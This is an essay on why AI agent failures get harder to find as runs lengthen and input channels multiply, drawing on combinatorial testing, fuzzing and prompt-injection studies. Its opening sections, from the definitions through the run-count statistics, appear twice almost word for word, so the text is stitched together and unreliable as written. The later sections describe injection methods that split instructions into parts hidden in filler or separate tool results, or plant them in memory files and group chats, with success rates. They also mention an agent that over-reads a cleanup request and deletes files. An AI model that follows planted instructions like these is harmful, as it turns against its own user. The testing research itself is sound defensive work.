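# How hard it is to find an AI agent's failures as interactions lengthen and input channels multiply

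## What is being searched when an agent is tested?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, whereas an agent arranging a meeting may search a mailbox, open a calendar, write to three colleagues and store a note for next time. An agent can also do damage that a chatbot cannot. *ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026), an automated framework for testing agents' security, lists leaked credentials, deleted files and corrupted memory that silently influences later sessions. Developers therefore try to find an agent's failures before its users or attackers do.

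Some failures follow from a single message. Others appear only after a particular sequence of messages, documents and tool results, so a tester who checks one message at a time will miss them. Three bodies of work are relevant to how fast the effort of finding these failures grows as interactions lengthen and more kinds of input reach the agent: combinatorial testing and fuzzing, from software engineering, and the study of multi-turn jailbreaks, from AI security.

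### Runs, channels and judges

An agent's trajectory is the full record of one run: messages, tool calls, tool results and changes to the environment. The record includes changes to the environment because an agent's own account of its work can be false. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that reports a successful booking at the end of its run, where success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

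The length of a run, or its horizon, is measured in turns or steps. A turn is one exchange with a user, and a step is a single action, usually a tool call. Ma and colleagues allow any number of tool calls between the user's message and the agent's reply. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks that unfold over long interactions, represents an interaction as a series of quadruplets, each with one prompt, one action, one observation and one response. Twenty turns might therefore mean twenty tool calls in one study and several hundred in another, so any figure for the horizon needs a unit.

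An agent receives content through input channels such as user messages, email, web pages, tool results and stored memory. In a conventional program, these would mostly carry data, and the instructions would be separate. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), points out that generative models combine the data and instruction channels. Any text the agent reads may therefore steer it, so a tester has to treat every channel as a possible source of failure.

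A failure is a trajectory that breaks a stated rule, for example by performing a prohibited action. A judge, human or automatic, decides whether that happened. Anthropic describes code-based judges as fast and reproducible but brittle, human judges as the standard of quality but slow and expensive, and language-model judges as flexible but in need of calibration against people. Ma and colleagues compared their model-based judge with a human annotator on 200 trajectories and found five false alarms and two misses. Their precision and recall figures imply that about 150 of those trajectories were harmless, which puts the false-alarm rate near 3%. That rate is good enough when a quarter of all runs fail. But if one run in 10,000 failed, people would have to review more than 300 false alarms for every real failure.

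The test budget is the number of runs, turns or model calls available to a tester. Ma and colleagues ran 1,512 attack cases three times each on eleven agents, or roughly 50,000 attack runs, and their whole evaluation used more than 20 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Few testers will be able to use much more than that on one question.

Four kinds of attack and test recur throughout the subject.

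A jailbreak is an input or conversation with which a user gets a model to do what its rules forbid. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the user spreads the attempt over several exchanges, many of which look harmless on their own.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to redirect the agent. The attacker is typically a third party, and NIST notes that the victim is often the agent's own user.

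Fuzzing tests a program automatically by generating or mutating many inputs and checking for failures. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that made the program do something new and mutate those further.

Combinatorial testing assumes that a failure may need only a few conditions to occur together, whatever the rest of the input contains. The tester builds a small set of tests, called a covering array, that includes every combination of values for every pair (or triple, or larger group) of factors.

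### An office assistant with 10³⁸ input histories

An AI office assistant might read four channels (its user's messages, email, web pages and its own stored memory) and work for 20 steps. If the content on each channel at each step is one of three kinds (routine, ambiguous, or carrying an instruction that the assistant should not follow), one step has 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs. Each step multiplies the number of possible input histories by 81, so 20 steps produce 81²⁰, or about 1.5 × 10³⁸. A tester who ran a billion of them every second would need more than 10²¹ years to finish.

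Adding a fifth channel raises this figure to about 5 × 10⁴⁷, and extending the horizon to 40 steps squares it. With *k* kinds of content, *c* channels and *T* steps, the count is *k*^(*cT*), which grows exponentially with both channels and steps. The model is crude because real emails come in more than three kinds and a real assistant does not read all four channels at every step.

A count of that size makes testing look hopeless, but it is only one of three quantities that discussions of agent testing tend to run together:

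- the number of possible histories;
- the probability that one test run fails;
- the number of runs needed to find a particular failure.

The number of runs needed to find a failure can be far smaller than the number of possible histories. Suppose that the tester draws all content at random, with the three kinds equally likely, and that the assistant always fails when the trigger is present. If the trigger is a forbidden instruction in the first email, a third of all histories contain it and the tester needs three runs on average. If a forbidden instruction in any of the 20 emails triggers the failure, 99.97% of histories contain one, and lengthening the run makes the failure easier to find. A failure that needs three particular kinds of content at three particular places, such as an email at step 3, memory at step 9 and a user message at step 15, occurs in one run in 27 on average. This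 rate is the same for runs of 20 and 40 steps, even though the number of histories grows from 10³⁸ to 10⁷⁶. Only a failure that depends on the exact content of all 80 places in a 20-step run needs about 10³⁸ runs.

So the number of histories must grow exponentially with horizon and channels, but the other two quantities need not. Whether they do depends on three facts about the agent that can't be learned by counting inputs: how many conditions its failures require, whether those conditions must occur in a certain order (testers of concurrent software call the number of ordering constraints the bug depth), and whether the hazard, the chance of failing at the next step, rises or falls during the run.

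The probability that a run fails can also mislead a tester who is looking for a particular failure. If an assistant mishandles ambiguous requests in one run out of ten, a tester will find that fault almost at once. The same assistant might also send out the payroll file in one run in a million, which would barely change its overall failure rate.

### What a number of runs can show

Let *p* be the probability that one run fails. The run passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *N* independent runs all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

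1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Butler and Finelli derive the same expression for conventional programs in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Applying it to them needs some justification, because a program is either correct or incorrect and does not wear out. They argue that the randomness comes from the program's environment, whose varying inputs reach the fixed faults at irregular times.

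Agents add another source of chance because a language model's outputs vary even for the same input, so Ma and colleagues ran each case three times. Averaged over the eleven agents, the attacks they designed specifically for agents produced the intended failure in at least one run in 47.4% of cases, and in all three runs in 21.8%. One input history can therefore lead to many trajectories, some of which fail, and a tester who tries each history once will miss failures in some of the histories tested.

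When *p* is small, a tester needs 1/*p* runs on average to see the first failure, and about 3/*p* runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. The table, with figures from Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), gives the probability that a tester sees no failures.

| True failure probability | 520 runs | 2,100 runs | 10,000 runs | 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
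| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A tester usually has the reverse problem, where *N* runs have produced no failures and *p* is unknown. To find how large *p* could be without making that record surprising, statisticians set the record's probability, (1 − *p*)^*N*, equal to a small number α and solve for *p*. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials, sets out this calculation, which gives an upper limit of 1 − α^(1/*N*).

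## What is being searched when an agent is tested?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. An agent arranging a meeting may search a mailbox, open a calendar, write to three colleagues and store a note for next time. Agents can do damage that a chatbot, which only answers questions, cannot. *ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026), an automated framework for testing agents' security, lists leaked credentials, deleted files and corrupted memory that silently influences later sessions. Developers therefore try to find an agent's failures before its users or attackers do.

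Some failures follow from a single message. Others appear only after a particular sequence of messages, documents and tool results, so a tester who checks one message at a time will never find them. Three bodies of work are relevant to how fast the effort of finding these failures grows as interactions lengthen and more kinds of input reach the agent: combinatorial testing and fuzzing, from software engineering, and the study of multi-turn jailbreaks, from AI security.

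### Runs, channels and judges

An agent's trajectory is the full record of one run: messages, tool calls, tool results and changes to the environment. Changes to the environment are included because an agent's account of its work can be false. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that ends its run by announcing a successful booking. The evaluator needs to check whether the reservation exists in the database.

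The length of an interaction can be measured in turns or steps. A turn is one exchange with a user, and a step is a single action, usually a tool call. Ma and colleagues allow any number of tool calls between the user's message and the agent's reply. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks that unfold over long interactions, represents an interaction as a series of quadruplets, each with one prompt, one action, one observation and one response. Twenty turns might therefore mean twenty tool calls in one study and several hundred in another, so any figure for the horizon, the length of a run, is ambiguous without its unit.

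An agent receives content through input channels such as user messages, email, web pages, tool results and stored memory. In a conventional program, these channels would mostly carry data, separate from the instructions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), notes that generative models combine the data and instruction channels. Any text the agent reads may therefore affect its behavior, so a tester has to treat every channel as a possible source of failure.

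A failure is a trajectory that breaks a stated rule, for example by performing a prohibited action. The judge is the human or automatic check that decides whether this happened. Anthropic describes code-based judges as fast and reproducible but brittle, human judges as the standard of quality but slow and expensive, and language-model judges as flexible but in need of calibration against people. Ma and colleagues compared their model-based judge with human labels on 200 trajectories and found five false alarms and two misses. Their precision and recall figures imply that about 150 of those trajectories were harmless, which puts the false-alarm rate near 3%. That rate is good enough when a quarter of all runs fail. If only one run in 10,000 failed, someone would have to read more than 300 false alarms for every real failure.

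The test budget is the number of runs, turns or model calls a tester can use. Ma and colleagues ran 1,512 attack cases three times each on eleven agents, or roughly 50,000 runs. Their evaluation used more than 20 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

A jailbreak is an input or conversation by which a user gets a model to do what its rules forbid. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the user spreads the attempt over several exchanges, many of which look harmless alone.

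In a prompt injection, an attacker tries to redirect an agent by hiding instructions in content it reads, such as an email or a web page. The attacker is typically a third party, and NIST notes that the victim is often the agent's own user.

Fuzzing is automated testing that generates or mutates many inputs and watches for failures. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that made a program do something new and mutate those further.

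Combinatorial testing assumes that a failure may need only a few conditions to occur at the same time, whatever the rest of the input contains. The tester builds a small set of tests, called a covering array, that includes every combination of values for every pair of factors, or for every triple or larger group.

### An office assistant with 10³⁸ input histories

Suppose an office assistant works for 20 steps and at each step reads four channels (its user's messages, email, web pages and its own stored memory). If the content on each channel is one of three kinds (routine, ambiguous, or carrying an instruction the assistant should not follow), each step has 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs. Over 20 steps, there are 81²⁰, or about 1.5 × 10³⁸, possible input histories. A tester who ran a billion of them every second would need more than 10²¹ years to finish.

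Adding a fifth channel raises this figure to about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Keeping four channels but extending the horizon to 40 steps squares the original figure. With *k* kinds of content, *c* channels and *T* steps, the count is *k* to the power *cT*, which grows exponentially in both channels and steps. The model is crude, because real emails come in more than three kinds and a real assistant does not read all four channels at every step.

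The number of possible histories does not determine the probability that one test run fails or the number of runs a tester needs to find a particular failure. Suppose the tester draws all content at random, with the three kinds equally likely, and the assistant always fails when the trigger is present. If the trigger is a forbidden instruction in the first email, a third of all histories contain it and the tester needs three runs on average. If a forbidden instruction in any of the 20 emails triggers the failure, 99.97% of histories contain one, and lengthening the run makes the failure easier to find. A failure that needs three particular kinds of content at three particular places, say in an email at step 3, in memory at step 9 and in a user message at step 15, occurs in one run in 27 on average. This rate is the same for runs of 20 and 40 steps, although the number of histories rises from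 10³⁸ to 10⁷⁶. Only a failure that depends on the exact content of all 80 places in a 20-step run needs some 10³⁸ runs.

The number of possible histories must grow exponentially with the length of the interaction and the number of input channels, but the probability of failure and the effort needed to find a given failure need not. Whether they do depends on how many conditions the agent's failures require, whether those conditions must occur in a certain order, and whether the hazard (the chance of failing at the next step) rises or falls during the run. In software testing, the number of ordering constraints is called the bug depth. We can't learn these things by counting possible inputs, because they depend on the agent.

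The overall failure probability can also mislead a tester who is looking for one particular failure. If an assistant mishandles ambiguous requests in one run out of ten, the tester will see that fault almost at once. The same assistant might also send out the payroll file in one run in a million, which would barely change its overall failure rate.

### What a number of runs can show

Let *p* be the probability that one run fails. The run passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *N* independent runs all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

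1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli derive the same expression for conventional programs. It needs some justification there, because a program is either correct or incorrect and does not wear out. They argue that the randomness comes from the program's environment, which sends varying inputs that reach the fixed faults at irregular times.

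Agents add another source of chance, because a language model can produce different outputs from the same input. For this reason, Ma and colleagues ran each attack case three times. Averaged over the eleven agents, 47.4% of the cases they had designed specifically for agents produced the intended failure in at least one run, and only 21.8% did so in all three. A tester who runs each case once will therefore miss some failures that the test suite can trigger.

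When *p* is small, a tester needs 1/*p* runs on average to see the first failure, and about 3/*p* runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. The table, with figures from Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), gives the probability that a tester sees no failures.

| True failure probability | 520 runs | 2,100 runs | 10,000 runs | 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
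| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A tester usually faces the reverse problem of estimating an unknown *p* after *N* runs without a failure. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a record would have a 5% probability, so (1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05. Solving for *p* gives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*), which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for small medical trials. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *Np* ≈ 3 and the limit is about 3/*N*. This is the rule of three, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends to surgeons so that they don't call a technique safe because no patient in a short series was harmed. Kaur applies it to AI testing, where no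 harmful outputs in 520 prompts leaves a 95% upper limit of 0.57%, or one in 174.

The arithmetic is simple, and most of the difficulty lies in its assumptions. One is that the runs are independent. Test suites often contain families of near-identical prompts, and a model that resists one member of a family will probably resist the rest. Kaur uses the standard correction, which divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average family size and *ρ* the correlation within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of only 0.1 the divisor is 1.9. The 520 prompts then carry about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the upper limit nearly doubles, to 1.1%. (Kaur treats this substitution as a rough guide only.)

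Deciding what counts as one trial causes as much trouble. Kaur counts a hundred probes, each shaped by the last reply, as a single trial. Testers of agents may also be tempted to test single steps and draw conclusions about whole tasks. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, where the tester hopes to see no successes. Suppose the task has four milestones and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. The paper calculates how many attempts the agent could then make in deployment before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. Based on these forty observations, the answer is 169 if every failed attempt sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

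The formula also holds only if *p* stays constant, as Butler and Finelli stress. An agent with persistent memory may well violate this, because what it stores in one run can change the next. Ma and colleagues start each test case in a fresh container, so memories don't carry over between tests, but in deployment they accumulate and can still change *p*.

### Ordinary use and deliberate attack

The most important assumption is about where the inputs come from. Littlewood and Wright, writing about safety-critical software, describe operational testing, which aims to generate test cases with the same statistical properties as real use. An operational test with no failures bounds the failure rate that users will meet. This is the right tool for failures that need no attacker, which agents also have. In an example from Ma and colleagues, an agent over-interprets a vague request to clean up a workspace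 and carries out destructive deletions.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that language models are now used so much that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent afterwards. If the office assistant fails in one run in 100,000, a tester who runs it 10,000 times will probably see no failures, but a company that runs it a million times a day will see about ten failures daily.

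An attacker chooses inputs for a purpose instead of drawing them from ordinary traffic, and may adapt them to what the agent does. Jiang and colleagues distinguish a malicious user, who replaces some of the instructions, from a malicious environment, in which someone replaces some of the agent's observations. In the office example, an outsider who controls only email and web pages can choose among 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹, histories. Such an attacker could find in an afternoon a trigger that ordinary correspondence would produce once in a thousand years.

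The rule of three does not protect against this. Kaur states formally that a clean result on one distribution of inputs places no upper limit on the failure rate under another, unless some further assumption links them. An agent's failure rate under attack also depends on the attacks used. When Ma and colleagues replaced standard injection techniques with attacks built for agents, the share of cases that produced a failure at least once in three runs rose from 22.9% to 47.4%, with the same eleven agents and the same judge. Better attacks might have raised it further.

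For deliberate attacks, the useful probability is the chance that an attacker with a given skill and budget succeeds, which is why attack studies often plot success against the number of attempts. This is harder to estimate than an ordinary failure rate because a company can sample its own traffic, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to draw tests from. NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate vulnerabilities that people with more time, resources or luck than the testers could exploit.

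## How does the difficulty grow with the number of input channels?

Every new input channel multiplies the number of possible input histories, but a tester who uses combinatorial testing can skip most of them, because a single test checks many small combinations of conditions at once. The number of tests required is easy to calculate once the tester knows how many conditions must combine to cause a failure. Researchers have good evidence about how many conditions it takes in conventional software, but very little for AI agents.

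### Nine tests instead of 81

The tester first lists the factors, which are the things that can differ between tests, and a finite set of values for each. For the office assistant at a single step, the factors are its four channels, and the values are routine content, ambiguous content, and content carrying a forbidden instruction. The tester then chooses an interaction strength, *t*, the largest number of factors that might have to act together to cause a failure. A covering array of strength *t* has *t*-way coverage, meaning that for any *t* factors, every combination of their values appears in at least one test.

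Testing all combinations at one step would take 81 tests. Suppose instead that the tester wants only pairs, so *t* = 2. There are six ways to choose two of the four channels and nine combinations of values for each choice, which makes 54 pairs. One test contains six pairs, so the tester needs at least nine tests, and nine are enough:

| Test | User message | Email | Web page | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
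| 1 | routine | routine | routine | routine |
| 2 | routine | ambiguous | ambiguous | ambiguous |
| 3 | routine | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| 4 | ambiguous | routine | ambiguous | forbidden |
| 5 | ambiguous | ambiguous | forbidden | routine |
| 6 | ambiguous | forbidden | routine | ambiguous |
| 7 | forbidden | routine | forbidden | ambiguous |
| 8 | forbidden | ambiguous | routine | forbidden |
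| 9 | forbidden | forbidden | ambiguous | routine |

Any two columns contain each of the nine possible pairs of values exactly once. If the assistant always fails when it reads an ambiguous email while its memory holds a forbidden instruction, test 8 will show it. The nine tests could miss a failure that needs three particular values, because they contain only 36 of the 108 possible triples.

Real systems rule out some combinations. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system with three operating systems, three browsers, two networks and two databases. One compatibility rule removes two of its 36 configurations, and nine tests cover every pair of values in the remaining 34.

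### What another channel costs

The reduction in tests is much larger with more factors. NIST's standard example is a device with 34 on-off switches, which has 2³⁴, or about 17 billion, possible settings. 33 tests are enough to cover every combination of settings for any three switches, and 85 are enough for any four.

A short argument shows why so few tests can be enough. Suppose there are *k* factors with *v* values each, and the tester fills in *N* tests by choosing every value at random. A particular combination of *t* values appears in a given test with probability *v*⁻ᵗ, so all *N* tests miss it with probability (1 − *v*⁻ᵗ)ᴺ. If C(*k*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* factors from *k*, there are C(*k*, *t*)*v*ᵗ combinations to cover, and the tests miss on average

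C(*k*, *t*) *v*ᵗ (1 − *v*⁻ᵗ)ᴺ

of them. The number missed is always a whole number, so if its average is below 1, some way of filling in the tests must miss none. Solving for *N* shows that

ln(C(*k*, *t*) *v*ᵗ) / −ln(1 − *v*⁻ᵗ)

tests, rounded up, suffice.

The number of factors, *k*, affects only the numerator. Since C(*k*, *t*) is at most *k*ᵗ, its logarithm is at most *t* ln *k*, so for a fixed interaction strength *t*, the number of tests grows with the logarithm of *k*. The denominator is close to *v*⁻ᵗ, so the number of tests grows exponentially with *t*. The table applies the formula to whole 20-step runs of the office assistant, treating each channel at each step as a separate factor.

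| Interaction strength | Tests for 4 channels (80 factors) | Tests for 8 channels (160 factors) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88 | 99 |
| 3 | 388 | 443 |
| 4 | 1,503 | 1,730 |
| 5 | 5,454 | 6,310 |
| 6 | 19,024 | 22,124 |

Doubling the channels squares the number of possible histories but adds only 12 to 16% to the number of tests. Raising the interaction strength by one roughly quadruples it. (These arrays cover content at fixed steps. Failures that depend on the order of events need a different kind of coverage.)

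Good construction methods need fewer tests than the formula gives. For the 34 switches, the formula gives 81 and 210 tests, while NIST needed 33 and 85. But no method can use fewer than *v*ᵗ tests, because any *t* factors have that many combinations of values and each test contains only one of them. The number of values therefore matters much more than the number of channels. If the tester sorted content into ten kinds instead of three, the minimum for three-way coverage would rise from 27 tests to 1,000.

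A tester looking for one particular failure doesn't need a covering array. For the three-condition failure that random inputs trigger once in 27 runs, 80 random runs give a 95% chance of finding it, whether the assistant has four channels or eight. The number of runs needed grows with the logarithm of the number of channels only when the tester has to catch every such failure.

### How many conditions do software failures need?

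All of this is useful only if *t* is small. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) presents evidence on how many conditions it takes to trigger real failures. In its example, it takes two conditions to make a microwave oven fail: the power must be on "High" and the timer must be at 20 minutes.

Their largest new source was 329 error reports from a NASA system, then in development, that gathers and stores scientific data. They compared these reports with earlier studies. In 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. In the bug databases of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six. A very small study examined an administrative database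 with only two known faults, and pairwise tests detected both.

According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors cause most failures, and progressively fewer failures involve three or more. NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule. In Qin and colleagues' summary of the fault studies, two-way tests could detect over 70% of faults and three-way tests about 90%. *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2016) reported that neither NIST nor anyone else had found a failure that involved more than six parameters.

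The rule is an observation from a small sample. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* lists six studies, in which the maximum number of conditions involved in a failure ranged from four to six, and describes the data as "certainly not conclusive". In one study, of an aircraft collision-avoidance module, researchers had planted the errors. The medical study began with 342 recalls but discarded 233 because the records didn't show which conditions triggered the failure. Failures with many conditions are presumably harder to diagnose, so they may be over-represented among the discarded recalls.

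Unnoticed failures pose a similar problem. If a failure needs ten conditions with three possible values each, it occurs in one random run in 59,049, and the people it affects might never reproduce it. However, Kuhn and colleagues found that failures in released products needed more common combinations than failures in development. They had expected the opposite, since the easy failures should already be gone by release. Some famous failures were also simple. A zero in one database field disabled the network of the warship USS Yorktown.

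Of the systems in their review, NASA's Remote Agent most resembles an AI agent and fits the rule least well. It was an expert system that planned the activities of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Pairwise tests found over 80% of the correctness and convergence bugs in its planning software, but only about half of those in its engine and interfaces. The researchers who tested it did not work out how many conditions it took to trigger the other bugs.

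Kuhn and colleagues also set two conditions for the method, and agents violate both. Inputs should have a small set of discrete values, and the software's behavior should not depend on complex sequences of events.

### Why the guarantee weakens for agents

Continuous inputs to a program can already take infinitely many values, so testers divide them into classes and assume that if the program handles one member of a class correctly, it handles the others correctly too. That assumption is often reasonable for a temperature or an altitude, but much less so for "an email with a forbidden instruction", because the same instruction can be worded in endless ways and an agent may resist one wording and follow another.

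*Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures how much wording matters. It studies prompt injections split into parts and scattered through long content, so that no part contains the whole instruction. Across seven models, an existing attack of this type with fixed wording succeeded in 5.1% of cases. When an automated search could rewrite the parts after seeing the agent's reactions, using at most 129 runs per case, 61.4% succeeded. A tester who sorts inputs into categories would probably put both attacks in the same category, and a covering array might include only one example from it.

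Chance weakens the guarantee further. Many of Ma and colleagues' attacks worked in some runs and not in others, so an agent can pass a test that contains a dangerous combination of categories. Suppose such a combination produces a failure in only one test out of ten, either because most wordings are harmless or because the agent's behavior varies. The formula above then gives about 3,900 tests instead of 388 for three-way coverage of the 80 factors. If the combination produces a failure in only one test in a million, as might happen with a carefully optimized attack, random examples from each category are no help.

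Combinations within a test can also interfere with each other. Seven of the nine tests in the table contain at least one forbidden instruction. An assistant that stops working as soon as it notices one may never read the other channels, and the tester would then wrongly count combinations involving those channels as covered. To avoid this, the tester would need to check the trajectory for what the assistant read, and add tests with fewer suspicious inputs.

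These objections apply less to the harness, the ordinary program code that passes content to the model and acts on its output. A harness has a finite number of branches, and combinatorial testing suits it well. But many developers have not yet tested single branch conditions, let alone pairs of them. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined how well existing test suites exercise the branches that depend on a language model's output. The tests fully covered only 14 of the 98 conditions that control how an agent's work is organized, and left 62 uncovered. Policy guards were the best-tested type, with 15 of 30 fully covered.

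### Changing two inputs at once

The most direct evidence on joint failures comes from models that answer questions about images. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) altered the image, the question or both in 1,500 image-question pairs. It used five types of change for images, such as blur, and five for questions, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. Each pair therefore had 20 altered images, 20 altered questions and 400 combinations of the two. Testing four models on all of these produced 2.6 million responses.

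They then looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly in the original form and under all 40 single alterations. Qwen2.5-VL failed 28.7% of these questions under at least one joint alteration, and the newer Qwen3-VL failed 25.8%. But fewer than 0.6% of the individual joint tests failed. All 1,111 of Qwen2.5-VL's failures came from 155 questions, averaging about seven failures in 400 tests per question. When Wan and Wang reran the failures of both Qwen models, about 90% recurred, so chance explains little of the effect.

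Their results also show that "pairwise" means little until the tester has defined the factors. If the altered image and the altered question are two factors with 20 values each, pairwise coverage requires all 400 joint tests. If type and strength are separate factors, there are four factors and 25 tests suffice. Those 25 tests cover every pair of factors, but a failure that needs a certain type and strength of blur together with a certain type and strength of typing error depends on all four. Wan and Wang compared several ways to spend 25 tests on each question:

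| How the tester chose 25 joint tests | Affected questions found, Qwen2.5-VL | Affected questions found, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering arrays | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest alterations first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

Pairwise arrays did better than chance but worse than the crude rule of trying the strongest alterations first, which beat even the best of 64 different arrays. The learned order did best, but obtaining it requires thorough testing of other models first. The models tested were fairly small, with at most eight billion parameters, and took no actions. For agents, knowing where failures tend to occur is probably more useful than spreading tests evenly.

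*TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) reports a more encouraging result on a different question, whether the accuracy of image and text models under three or four simultaneous alterations can be predicted from their accuracy under one or two. It trains a simple statistical model to make the prediction. If alterations act independently, their effects multiply, so a model that keeps 90%, 80% and 70% of its answers correct under three separate alterations should keep 50.4% correct under all three together. The method also learns from pairs that depart from this pattern. On five tasks, its aggregate error was below 7%, and it needed 60–80% fewer model runs than exhaustive testing.

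An error of a few percentage points is acceptable in an average but far too large for finding rare failures. It would hide the joint failures that Wan and Wang reported, which occurred in under 0.6% of tests. Arif and colleagues also acknowledge that their estimates can be wrong when three or more alterations interact in ways that don't show up in pairs.

### Failure rates differ sharply between channels

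Researchers have mostly tested agents one channel at a time. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran OpenClaw, an agent with access to its user's files and accounts, on a real machine with test accounts for email, chat and a cryptocurrency wallet. They planted instructions in one channel per test and ran the same 169 cases with each of five language models.

| Channel | Cases per model | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
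|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Links to code repositories | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| Local documents | 50 | 0% | 50% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 20% |
| Public tutorial posts | 50 | 0% | 20% |

The group-chat result occurred because OpenClaw labeled messages from any group member as if its own user had written them, whereas it labeled emails and web pages as tool results. The choice of model made no difference. A tester who looked only at email and tutorial posts would have missed the system's worst fault, which required only one condition.

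The low figures are less certain than they look. A rate of 0% in 50 cases would have a 95% upper limit of 5.8% even if the cases were independent, and these were not, because they combined ten attack techniques with five goals. Zhao and colleagues also note that they did not repeat runs to measure random variation.

A model's relative vulnerability to attacks through stored memory can depend on the attack's goal. In ten trials per case, *Bad Memory* (2026) found that instructions planted in memory files stole credentials more often from weaker models such as GPT-5.2 than from stronger ones such as GPT-5.5. But when the planted text promoted a particular credit card, GPT-5.5 recommended that card every time.

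Developers have begun to publish separate attack success rates for different settings. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 0% over 200 attempts in a coding environment and 17.8% for a single attempt when the model operated a graphical interface, both without safeguards. For the later Claude Opus 4.8, it gives 7.03% for single attempts at coding and 31% for browser use before safeguards. An automated tool carried out the coding attacks on Opus 4.8 and professional testers carried out the browser attacks, so the gap may reflect the attackers as well as the channel.

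Anthropic then tested Claude Opus 5 on 129 browser scenarios, and The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded. If the scenarios were independent, the 95% upper limit on the success rate for attacks of the same kind would be 2.3%. Anthropic says that, within agent safety, Opus 5 improved most over its predecessor in resisting prompt injection during coding, computer use and browsing.

The effort required for tests like these grows at most in proportion to the number of channels, which is manageable. An attacker can choose the weakest channel, so the highest rate matters more than the average, and a new channel may be weaker than all the existing ones. However, these tests provide only one-way coverage, in combinatorial testing terms, so they cannot reveal a failure that needs content from two channels.

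### Failures that need several inputs

Lee and colleagues show that such failures are possible. On the four models where splitting up the instruction had helped most, they compared complete and split instructions, with and without 8,000 tokens of filler text around them. They optimized each version separately with the same budget.

| | No filler | 8,000 tokens of filler |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 29.3% | 25.3% |
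| Instruction in parts | 0.0% | 75.3% |

Adding filler and splitting the instruction together more than doubled the success rate from its 29.3% baseline, although filler alone lowered it to 25.3% and splitting alone lowered it to zero. A tester who changed one factor at a time might reasonably conclude that neither was dangerous.

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues placed the parts of each attack in separate tool results. Averaged over seven models, 40.7% of attacks succeeded with 8,000 tokens of filler and 47.6% with 16,000. Rates for individual models ranged from zero for GPT-5.6-Luna to 96.3% for Ministral-3-14B. Separate tool results can come from the same channel, as when an agent reads two emails, but either way a filter that inspects each result on its own checks only one part of the attack at a time.

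They also tested how many of the parts an attack needed. They took attacks that had worked on the same four models, replaced one of the two main parts with neutral text, and ran each attack three more times. Success fell to between 0% and 29%, depending on the model and the environment. Most of these attacks therefore needed both parts, and since split instructions never worked without filler, they needed at least three conditions in all. Because the researchers designed the attacks to work this way, the result doesn't show how common such failures are otherwise.

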